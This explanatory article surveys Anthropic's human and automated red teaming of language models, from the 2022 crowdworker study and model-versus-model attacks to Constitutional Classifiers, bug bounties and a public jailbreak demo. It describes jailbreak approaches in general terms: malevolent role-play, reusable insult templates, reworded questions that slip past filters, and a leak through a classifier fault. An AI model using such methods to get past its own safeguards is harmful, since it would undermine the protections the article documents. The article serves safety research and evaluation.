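# Anthropic's view on human versus automated red teaming of language models

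## Red teaming by people and by models, and Anthropic's stated position

Red teaming, a term from security testing, means deliberately attacking an AI system to find harmful behaviour before others do. An attack on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is usually text: a question, a false pretext or a long conversation meant to draw out an answer the developer wants the model to withhold. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops Claude, has used members of the public, specialists and other language models as attackers, and since 2022 it has published its views on what each can and cannot find.

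Language models need this kind of testing because they accept any text. Nobody can list everything a person might type to a chatbot, the way the maker of a tax calculator can list and check its inputs. A static benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored questions, covers only what somebody thought to include. Anthropic made this case in a September 2022 policy memo, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The memo summarises a study of the same name by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), a large experiment the company ran with crowdworkers (people hired online for short paid tasks). According to the memo, developers can use the results to locate specific weaknesses and can train safer models on the attacks.

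In manual red teaming, people write the attacks, while in automated red teaming, a language model or another program generates them. People can follow hunches, but they have to be paid and they get tired. A program can produce half a million questions, but most of them will be dull, and something then has to read and judge half a million replies. A method for automated red teaming can be good at writing attacks and bad at judging the answers, or the reverse.

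### One model attacking another

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Tay as their example of what hand-written tests miss. They did the work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Ethan Perez was at Anthropic within months and co-wrote its crowdworker study.

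In their procedure, a "red" model writes a test question and the target model replies. A classifier then reads both and estimates how likely the reply is to be offensive, and the researchers collect the questions that led to offensive replies. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The red model was also Gopher, with different instructions.

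In the simplest method, the team gave the red model the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until it had written 500,000 different ones. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that came to 18,444 failures, and no person had to write any of the questions.

The researchers then tried to raise the share of questions that drew offensive replies. They showed the red model examples of its own questions, favouring those that had worked, and in another version they trained it further on the successful ones. Reinforcement learning raised the share most. It rewarded the red model when the classifier judged a reply offensive and penalised it for drifting too far from its original way of writing. The penalty had a weight of α and the reward a weight of 1 − α. With α at 0.3, the lowest value tested, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. However, 78%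 of those questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well, so the red model kept asking. A high attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer) can therefore come from one weakness found thousands of times.

For comparison, the team took 2,598 opening questions from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset written by paid human attackers. With α at 0.4, the red model's questions were about as difficult and as varied as the human ones, and no method was best on both measures. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning versions and 2.3% for the plain list. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies from the chatbot, 37 did not appear in the human dataset.

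Automation also made it easy to look for other harms. Perez and colleagues ran a different check on the replies to the same 500,000 questions and found 1,709 that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training data.

The weak point is the classifier. People can sort out false alarms afterwards, but a harm the classifier fails to recognise won't appear in the results, and a hate speech detector will miss misinformation. The red model also has blind spots, since it tends towards topics and groups that were common in its training data. The system involved more human work than its name suggests, because the classifier had learned what counts as offensive from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the same human-written dataset. The authors recommended the method for "complementing manual testing" and did not expect it to find every critical oversight.

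### Anthropic's comparison of methods

On 12 June 2024 Anthropic published a post, "Challenges in Red Teaming AI Systems", comparing the methods it had tried. Lazzaro (2024), in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*, a report for Fortune, lists four: testing by domain experts, testing by language models, testing of new kinds of input such as images, and open-ended testing by the general public. Anthropic complained in the post that the field had no common practice. Two developers may test for the same threat in different ways, so nobody can say whose model is safer.

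In domain-expert red teaming, specialists in a particular harm test the model. Lazzaro summarizes its benefit as depth, because people who know a threat well notice problems that others would miss. But it is hard to scale and narrow in scope. It also tends to find isolated failures, which may be serious but are hard to fix and are weak evidence of how safe the model is in most everyday use.

For harms covered by its usage policy, Anthropic calls this work policy vulnerability testing. *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes the process. Anthropic staff and outside specialists choose a topic, such as the mechanics of voting. The specialists write questions and put each to the model several times, starting with what an ordinary voter might ask (such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts) and moving on to hostile prompts. They compare the answers with the correct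 ones and with company policy, and then both groups meet to decide what to fix. In the first tests on voting, an earlier Claude model sometimes gave wrong or outdated registration rules, and the work led to about ten remedies. Anthropic later said it had run more than a dozen rounds of such testing on elections. In child safety, Anthropic's own specialists lead the red teaming, and the company used advice from the child-protection organisation Thorn on the signs of grooming to update its classifiers.

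A second branch of expert work concerns national security: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. A third deals with language and culture, since most red teaming is done in English and from an American perspective. According to *Anthropic Explores Challenges and Methods in AI Red Teaming* (Moen, 2024), Anthropic worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation to test in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay on topics that matter to Singaporeans.

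Open-ended testing is at the opposite extreme from expert work. It includes crowdworkers who choose their own lines of attack, and public events such as the 2023 challenge at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where participants attacked models from eight developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic's later bounty contests were similar, with prizes and a much narrower target. Lazzaro notes that the post listed more benefits relative to drawbacks for this group than for any other. Many of the benefits go to the participants, who learn something and get a say in how AI is tested. The events can reveal risks and help harden a system, but they offer much more breadth than depth.

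Anthropic had criticized crowdworker experiments more bluntly the previous autumn. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) called them expensive and slow, and warned that they can expose workers to harmful material. Results also vary with how creative and motivated the workers are, so a low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the workers were unmotivated.

### From expert probing to a repeatable test

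Anthropic's 2023 biology project shows what experts add to red teaming and why the company did not want to depend on them for every test. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that Anthropic worked with leading biosecurity specialists for more than 150 hours over six months. They began with a threat model, which set out what information is dangerous, how the pieces combine, and how accurate and how frequent a model's correct answers would have to be before they mattered. A layperson would struggle to supply this, because causing harm usually requires combining many correct pieces of information, and an answer can sound alarming but be useless. The specialists also learned to jailbreak the model (get past its safeguards) and assessed its answers. They worked through a secure interface without the monitoring that protects the public version.

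The red teamers found that the model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most areas but more common in others, and larger models seemed to do better. Anthropic judged that the model gave a would-be attacker little help at the time, but that this help was growing fast. It thought the risk could become real within two to three years if developers did nothing. It also found that changing the training and filtering the model's output made harmful answers harder to get.

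Part of this was arguably capability elicitation, which means testing what a model can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people often use that term and "red teaming" interchangeably. The two are hard to separate in biology, because a jailbreak matters only if the model can provide dangerous information.

An important objective for Anthropic was to build "new, automated evaluations based on expert knowledge". Those 150 hours of scarce expertise covered current models in one field, and the company wanted to repeat the measurement on later models, including ones able to use tools. Anthropic also noted that some national-security testing needs people with security clearances, who may be unable to tell the developer everything they found. It called red teaming at that stage "more art than science". The company has since worked with government testers in the United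 States and Britain, and it reports that deeper access to its systems made the testers' red teaming more effective.

In its elections work, Anthropic turned expert tests into automated ones by giving a language model a handful of the specialists' questions and having it write hundreds more in the same format. The company could then test several versions of Claude with them in minutes. People still had to check the generated questions. Staff reviewed a random sample of 64 from a set of more than 700 about European elections and judged 89% to be relevant extensions of the expert work. Where checking the facts took specialist knowledge, Anthropic went back to the experts.

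Anthropic gained a test it could run before and after a fix. After adding Claude's knowledge cutoff date to its system prompt, for example, the company measured whether Claude mentioned that date when it should, and reported a 47.2% improvement. Anthropic continued to use the method, and a later update described an election test of 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests.

A test like this automates the repetition of an attack. The experts had already found the weakness, and the model wrote variations on it. Searching for new weaknesses is harder to automate.

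### The attack-and-retrain loop

The 2024 post described a scheme that goes some way towards this. Anthropic picks a behaviour it wants to prevent, and a model acts as the red team by generating attacks likely to produce it. In the blue team step, the company fine-tunes a model on the results, training it further on those examples so that it resists such attacks. The cycle can then repeat. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic hopes that repeated rounds will "devise new attack vectors" and "ideally" make the systems more robust. Perez and colleagues had suggested something close to this in 2022, when they proposed training the attacking and defending models together.

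Lazzaro lists the benefits as quick iteration and easier testing for a wide range of risks. The main drawback is that each round trains the defender only against attacks similar to those the red model produced, so the defender stays vulnerable to anything the red model never tries. If the red model settles on its own version of the "invisible" question, the defender will learn to resist very little else. Anthropic had raised a related worry in 2023 that tests written by models may carry over the models' biases and fabrications in ways that are hard to disentangle.

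Anthropic did speak of replacement once, in the same 2023 post. It wrote that in Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, "we replace human red teaming with model-based red teaming", and that people found the resulting models more harmless than models that humans had red-teamed. The original paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), supports a weaker description, because people still wrote some of the attacks. The first stage of training used 182,831 red-team prompts, of which crowdworkers had written 42,496, or 23%, and a model the rest. The second stage added 491,142 more from a model, which brought the human share down to about 6%. The method entirely removed human labelling of which answers were less harmful, but crowdworkers still carried out the final comparison of the models.

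### What "complement" commits Anthropic to

Anthropic was more careful in its 2024 post, saying in a sentence VentureBeat quotes that it was interested in how more capable models might "complement manual testing" by carrying out attacks of their own. The statement is tentative and does not claim that models attack better than people or will replace them. Read with the biology and elections work, it suggests a division of labour in which people define the harm and find the first examples, models generate more examples and rerun them, and people check a sample. The post describes a model doing the search itself only in the attack-and-retrain loop.

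The five policy requests Moen lists also imply that people will stay involved. Anthropic wanted governments to fund technical standards through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to fund independent bodies that can test models alongside developers. It also asked them to encourage a market of certified professional red teamers, access for vetted outside testers, and company policies that tie the release of new models to red-teaming results.

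Lazzaro and Moen present the post as listing advantages and disadvantages, without a measured comparison of people and models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) has since analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a set of 30 hacking challenges run by the security firm Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although in some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual attackers were about five times faster. However, the users chose their own methods, and only 5.2% of them automated anything. People who write a program to attack a model are probably more skilled and persistent than those who type by hand, so some of the difference may be due to the attackers rather than automation.

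## The 2022 experiment with 324 crowdworkers

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to provoke its language models into harmful answers. Ganguli and colleagues published the study on 22 August 2022, with a dataset of 38,961 attacks. Although the models are now obsolete, the study is still useful for judging manual red teaming because the researchers described their procedure in detail and were frank about its faults.

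### The task

Most of the workers (307) came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online jobs, and the other 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. Each chatted with an AI assistant without knowing which of twelve models was answering. Their instructions were to "make the AI behave badly", with a few example topics, but they could otherwise choose their own method. They were supposed to keep to one topic per conversation, avoid obvious profanity and write down their plan before they began.

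After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues showed two because a model can give different answers to the same message, so the worker had twice as many chances to catch a bad one. They also wanted pairs of replies with one marked as worse, which Anthropic could use for training. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Five conversations made up one paid task.

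The researchers did not define "harmful" for the workers because they thought the concept was too complex and subjective. They relied on the workers' own judgement instead.

### How the choices became a score

Anthropic used the pairs to train a preference model, a language model that reads a conversation and gives each of the assistant's replies a score, with higher scores for less harmful replies. According to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, if two replies differ in score by Δ, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^−Δ). This probability is 50% for a difference of 0 and about 73% for a difference of 1. Ganguli and colleagues scored each attack by taking the lowest score among the assistant's replies in the conversation.

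The workers attacked four types of model, each in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Nearly half of the attacks targeted the largest prompted model, because those attacks supplied the pairs used to train the preference model.

| Model type | How it worked | Attacks at 2.7B / 13B / 52B | Harmlessness score as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation showed the model the chat format | 1,151 / 2,587 / 1,414 | Flat |
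| Prompted | Fourteen sample conversations showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044 / 2,174 / 17,739 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and the worker saw the two that the preference model scored as least harmful | 1,445 / 1,263 / 1,273 | Flat, at a high level |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Further training rewarded the model for replies that the preference model scored highly | 2,498 / 2,292 / 3,081 | Rose |

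### What the attacks found

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. The ratings clustered at 0 and 4, so most people felt they had either failed or succeeded outright.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference for the other types. Rejection sampling gave the most protection overall, though at 52 billion parameters the RLHF model scored just as well. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that the rejection-sampling models did well by being evasive, which makes a model harmless but less helpful.

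The RLHF result depends on the preference model's scores, but the workers' own ratings show no clear trend with model size. Anthropic had also trained the RLHF models to raise those scores, so the researchers expected them to do well. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models learning to score well rather than becoming less harmful. Even the best-protected models gave some very harmful replies.

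Reviewers later sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks by subject. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and "non-violent unethical behaviour" such as lying and cheating. Attacks of this last kind succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. "Other" was also a common label, which suggests that a list of harms written in advance would have missed some of what the workers tried. The full dataset contained 916 attempts to extract personal information. The team checked some of the addresses the models had supplied and found that they were invented.

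### Why the harmlessness prompt failed against people

The results for the prompted models are the most useful for comparing test methods. A year earlier, the same fourteen sample conversations had looked like an easy and effective safety measure. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested them in two ways in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wrote about 200 pairs of answers, roughly 50 of them about harm, and checked whether a model favoured the better answer in each pair. They also gave the models 1,000 fixed opening passages, half of them labelled toxic, and used an automated detector to score what the models wrote next. The prompt improved the results on both tests, and its benefit on the toxic passages grew with model size.

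Prompting made no discernible difference against the crowdworkers. At 52 billion parameters, the prompted model even appeared more harmful than the plain one on the preference model's score. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the fixed passages may have been less adversarial than a conversation with someone trying to cause trouble.

That could happen because a worker can adapt to the model's replies, while a fixed passage gives the model only one chance to go wrong. A worker can notice which requests the model goes along with and push further in that direction. In this experiment the worker also picked the worse of two replies at every turn, so the conversation tended to become more harmful. The sample conversations taught the models to be polite, which was enough to lower a toxicity score. But none of them showed an assistant resisting a harmful request, and a persistent attacker could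 get around the politeness.

This favours live attackers over fixed test sets, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The two studies measured different things, since a toxicity detector detects only offensive language and the workers could seek any kind of harm. It also doesn't show that the attacker must be human. The fixed tests lacked an opponent that reacts, and a program can react too. The red models that Perez and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had already adapted to their target's weaknesses, although they asked only single questions.

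### How broad the attacks were

Although 324 workers took part, about 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at it than others. Ganguli and colleagues reran their analysis, adjusting for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the plan and the hiring platform, and the main results held. This supports the comparison between models, but it can't make up for the limited variety of people behind most of the attacks. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, about two-thirds had a degree, twice the national share, and none gave an age under 25.

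Some workers saved effort with templates. In one template, the worker asked for an insulting term for a given target that began with a given letter, and could then change the target or the letter and submit it again. Mechanical Turk workers earned money per task, so reusing a template was sensible. Similarly, the red model of Perez and colleagues kept generating questions about invisibility. In both cases there was an incentive to repeat whatever was quick or effective, and little incentive to look for something new. Specialists in content moderation had advised Anthropic to pay workers for their time instead of by quota, but the company could do that only on Upwork.

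The crowdworkers also missed some types of attack. The models had trained partly on Python code, yet the researchers saw no attempts to get harmful code out of them. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found that the RLHF model would produce offensive material if asked to play a malevolent character, but the released dataset contained no attacks of that type. Role-play needs no technical knowledge, so a lack of technical expertise doesn't explain why the workers missed it. The staff knew that RLHF had made the model eager to help and exploited that, while the workers didn't know which type of model they were talking to.

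### Who decides that an attack worked

To check the self-ratings, three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model, and rated them on the same scale from 0 to 4. The team then measured agreement among the four people, including the original attacker, with Fleiss's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

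κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of raters and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The result was 0.32, so the raters' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

The scale was part of the problem, because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as just as different as a 0 and a 4. When the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and lower ratings as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Leaving out the original attacker raised it to 0.55. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.49 means that people agreed on about three conversations in four. That is a weak basis for a precise success rate, and the 35% figure comes from the attackers' ratings alone. Bai and colleagues had found similar disagreement over choices between replies. On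 a sample of about 320, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

*STAR* (2024), which proposes a more sociotechnical approach to red teaming, argues that disagreement can reflect real differences between people about what is harmful, rather than mistakes, and that averaging it away loses information. This is a good argument when people are judging offensive jokes, but it doesn't help with chemistry, where an answer either works or doesn't.

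Some workers asked the model for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether they could tell a working recipe from nonsense. They suggested bringing in outside organisations with the relevant expertise, and Anthropic's biology project the following year took much the same approach. Later evidence suggests the worry was justified. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that ratings of dangerous content in the PluriHarms data could swing by 100 points when a prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. Raters appeared to react to how alarming the text looked.

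Automated raters also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 13 used human annotation. They also ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 replies. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, a fourfold difference due only to the choice of evaluator. Agreement with a human's labels, on a related kappa measure for two raters, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, though those labels came from one person and are only a reference point. Automated attacks need to be judged just as human ones do, so automating the attacker doesn't avoid this problem.

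### What it cost

Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, the 38,961 attacks would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. This is an estimate, since the Upwork workers earned $20 an hour and reviewing cost extra, but it is consistent with the researchers' figure of at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers. If 35% of the attacks succeeded, each success cost about $4 to $5 in wages.

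But Ganguli and colleagues also wrote that engineering time and computing raised the total at least tenfold, so wages were at most about a tenth of the cost. Automated red teaming would save the wages, but it still needs engineers and computers, and probably more computing per attack. It saves money mainly when it is repeated, because a program can attack the next model without anyone hiring workers again.

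Reading other people's harmful conversations apparently caused the reviewers little distress. When Anthropic surveyed them, their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 were 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and some called the work fun. However, the survey drew 49 responses from only 15 people, all of whom had chosen to do the work and could skip any conversation.

The researchers concluded that manual red teaming by crowdworkers is "expensive (and possibly slow) to do at scale". They planned to compare manual and automated methods directly on how effective and varied the attacks were.

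### What happened to the data

Anthropic first used the workers' choices between replies for training. In their April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues describe a core set of about 42,000 such comparisons from red teaming, roughly four per conversation. They regretted having workers always choose the more harmful reply, because the conversations got worse as a result and the data contained many examples of bad behaviour but few of good ways to handle a difficult request. They advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

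An outside audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), found the same weakness. The auditors read about 4,200 of the replies that counted as the less harmful of their pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were still harmful. Some of the prompts weren't attacks, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. When the auditors trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe requests, up from almost none with the helpfulness data alone. The workers' choices did teach it caution, but it also refused 34% of safe requests.

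*Constitutional AI* later took its human-written attack prompts from this line of work but did not use the workers' judgments. Bai and colleagues showed examples of the prompts to a language model, which wrote another 140,335, more than three for every human-written one.

The team also used the workers' ratings to check whether models could recognise harm. They selected 254 conversations in which the attacker and an independent reviewer had both given the lowest possible score for harmfulness or both given the highest. This made for a clean test but left out the cases where people had struggled to agree.

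Bai and colleagues hoped that Anthropic might no longer need "an army of human red teamers" for what they called rather unsavoury work. In the same passage, they warned that developers could more easily release models that people had not thoroughly tested or observed if there was less need for human feedback.

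## Bounty hunters and automated tests against the same safeguards

Starting in 2024, Anthropic again invited hundreds of people to attack its models. This time they tried to get past a set of filters around the model, and their pay depended on results. Anthropic also tested filters from the same family with thousands of machine-generated prompts, so the human and automated results are easier to compare than in its earlier work.

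### Filters trained on written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what a user sends to a model and what the model sends back. Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) how they first wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. A helpful-only model (one trained to be helpful but not to refuse) then wrote questions and answers of both the allowed and blocked kinds. The team translated and reworded these to add variety, then trained two language models on them. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

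The team had also tried fine-tuning models on successful attacks, much as in the attack-and-retrain loop. In preliminary experiments, what the models learned did not transfer reliably from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to code.

To help train the first version of the classifiers, the researchers gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new ones, which improved the classifiers. They left this material out of a later version that covered only chemical weapons, because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful ones. Anthropic relied mainly on people to test whether the classifiers would hold against a determined attacker.

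### Why Anthropic looked for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic asked the attackers for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on all or nearly all of the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues were most worried about people without scientific training who want to make a weapon. Such people can't check whether an answer is right, and they need specific help with many separate steps, so they couldn't finish with an attack that works on only one question in five.

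In a 2025 blog post also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

The paper contains a simple model that speaks to his objection. Suppose a process has N steps and fails if any step fails. With an unguarded model's help, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the safeguards on, an attacker as good as the best one Anthropic saw has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer, which again gives 95% success, and a 40% chance of getting a partial answer, which gives 50%. The chance of completing one step is then

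0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. Over five steps, it falls only from 77% to 27%. The argument for counting only universal jailbreaks is therefore stronger for long processes than for short ones. It also assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake, and Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative for these reasons. An attacker who could find the easy steps in a textbook would need the language model only for the hard ones, and a partial jailbreak might cover those.

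Anthropic has since moved some way towards Willison's position. Its 2026 tests also count attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight questions. In mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale has four factors: the jailbreak's breadth, how much the attacker gains, how easily they can turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. Even a narrow jailbreak can get a high rating if what it produces is dangerous enough.

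### How a model graded the answers

In the crowdworker study, researchers had doubted that they could tell a working recipe from nonsense. For the bounty, Anthropic used rubric grading, in which a language model scores an answer against a list of details that a harmful answer would contain. To make the list, a helpful-only model first answered each question without safeguards, and a language model then extracted the details from those answers. In the private bounty, an attacker's answer counted if it scored at least half the average for the helpful-only answers.

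This held every participant to the same standard and didn't depend on how alarming a text looked to a reader. But the standard came from another model's answers, which may be wrong. An answer can also earn points by mentioning the right topics without explaining how to do anything.

### The private bounty

Anthropic ran its first test with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses). About 800 people applied. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model score most applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Participants had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report.

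Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate against self-reported hours, so it may be too high. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour. That matches what it paid the Upwork crowdworkers in 2022, although the bounty money went to participants who got results.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants submitted 113 reports, and the researchers analysed 85 after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions in half the detail an unguarded model gave. When the researchers required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report contained more than five answers, and the best participant's reports together contained six. Some of the nine might have counted as high-risk under the rule Anthropic adopted later.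 The results also depended on the choice of questions, since more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest one and only four contained an answer to the hardest.

One report seemed at first to answer every question, but the participant had benefited from a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged a reply. Testing only the classifier's judgements would have missed this fault, because those judgements were correct.

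Many of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading. Their long or general answers touched on enough of the listed topics to earn points. One such answer scored 8 out of 12, compared with 10 for an unguarded model's answer, but the researchers judged it much less useful to someone trying to cause harm. So the scores probably overstate how much dangerous information the participants obtained. They may also understate what the participants could have done, since people who can win money by satisfying a rubric have less reason to look for a real way past the filter. The crowdworkers had responded similarly to their incentives by reusing templates.

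The main limitation was that the prototype filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a product unusable. A filter that refuses this much can stop more attacks, so the bounty showed that strong resistance was possible, but not that Anthropic could offer it to customers.

### Ten thousand generated prompts

Anthropic meant the later chemical-weapons version to be practical. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and used 23.7% more computing power. In a test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate against Claude from 86% to 4.4%.

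People had supplied many of the ideas behind these prompts. The researchers combined elements from published jailbreaks, their own red teaming and programs that alter text. They discarded prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model, and set aside 5,681 attempts built from elements that were not in the training data.

This test had a lower bar for success than the private bounty. An answer needed to cover only a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only answer, including at least two harmful ones, so the success rate would probably have been below 4.4% under the bounty's rule. But the researchers had tuned the classifiers' sensitivity, within limits on false alarms, to catch as many prompts as possible from what appears to be the same collection. That would make the result look better than it would on new attacks.

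At a rate of 4.4%, about 440 of every 10,000 attempts still succeed. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.956ⁿ, which passes 50% at 16 attempts and reaches 89% at 50. Real attempts are not independent, because variations on a bad idea tend to keep failing and a good idea may work repeatedly. A persistent attacker can learn from the replies which methods fail, drop them, and repeat the one that works, so the average is a poor guide to how long such an attacker would need.

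The researchers also reran a random tenth of the prompts that participants had written during the private bounty. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against a normally trained one, but only 0.5% got past the prototype's two classifiers. The first two figures are low probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid the filters. An improved version of the classifiers did even better on these prompts and refused far less ordinary traffic, but participants had written the prompts against the old version, and the replay gave them no chance to adapt to the new one.

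### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demo in which anyone could try to get past the safeguards on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. About 14,000 people tried it, but Anthropic based its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

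Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline, because they had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the approach for several questions, and judged the other two methods not universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, so the early failures partly reflect a period with no prize money.

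Anthropic did not say outright which version of the classifiers the demo used, but it was probably the practical chemical-weapons version or something very close to it. The subject matches, and a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic would have been an odd choice for a public trial of a system Anthropic hoped to deploy. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a January 2026 summary, contains another clue. It describes a first generation that cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, then reports that participants in a bounty found one universal jailbreak. The private bounty had found none, so this most likely refers to the demo.

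If that is right, people found a universal jailbreak within a week in a system that had blocked more than 95% of generated attacks. The two results are compatible because the automated test measured how the filters performed across a collection of mostly known methods, while the demo measured whether anyone in a large crowd could find a method that worked throughout.

Anthropic pointed out two ways the demo was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. These points are reasonable, but a real attacker would also have more than a week.

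The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later found that running the grader again would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It rechecked the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth, so these errors probably didn't change the number of winners.

Stricter filters may be the main reason the private bounty found no universal jailbreak, but the demo also had far more participants, faster feedback, fewer questions and a narrower subject. Comparing the two contests can't show how much each difference mattered.

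### The 2026 successor

Anthropic continued to run bounties as it changed the design. In May 2025, it invited researchers to attack an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The participants then moved on to Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four systems, apparently including results from these two campaigns.

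The newest system screens all traffic with a probe, a calculation that takes very little compute and uses the numbers the guarded model produces internally as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the user's message and the reply together. In a month of testing on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

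Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4, at half detail |
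| One filter that reads both sides | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1, at half detail |
| Two filters in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None at similar detail to an unguarded model |
| Newest system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None at half detail |

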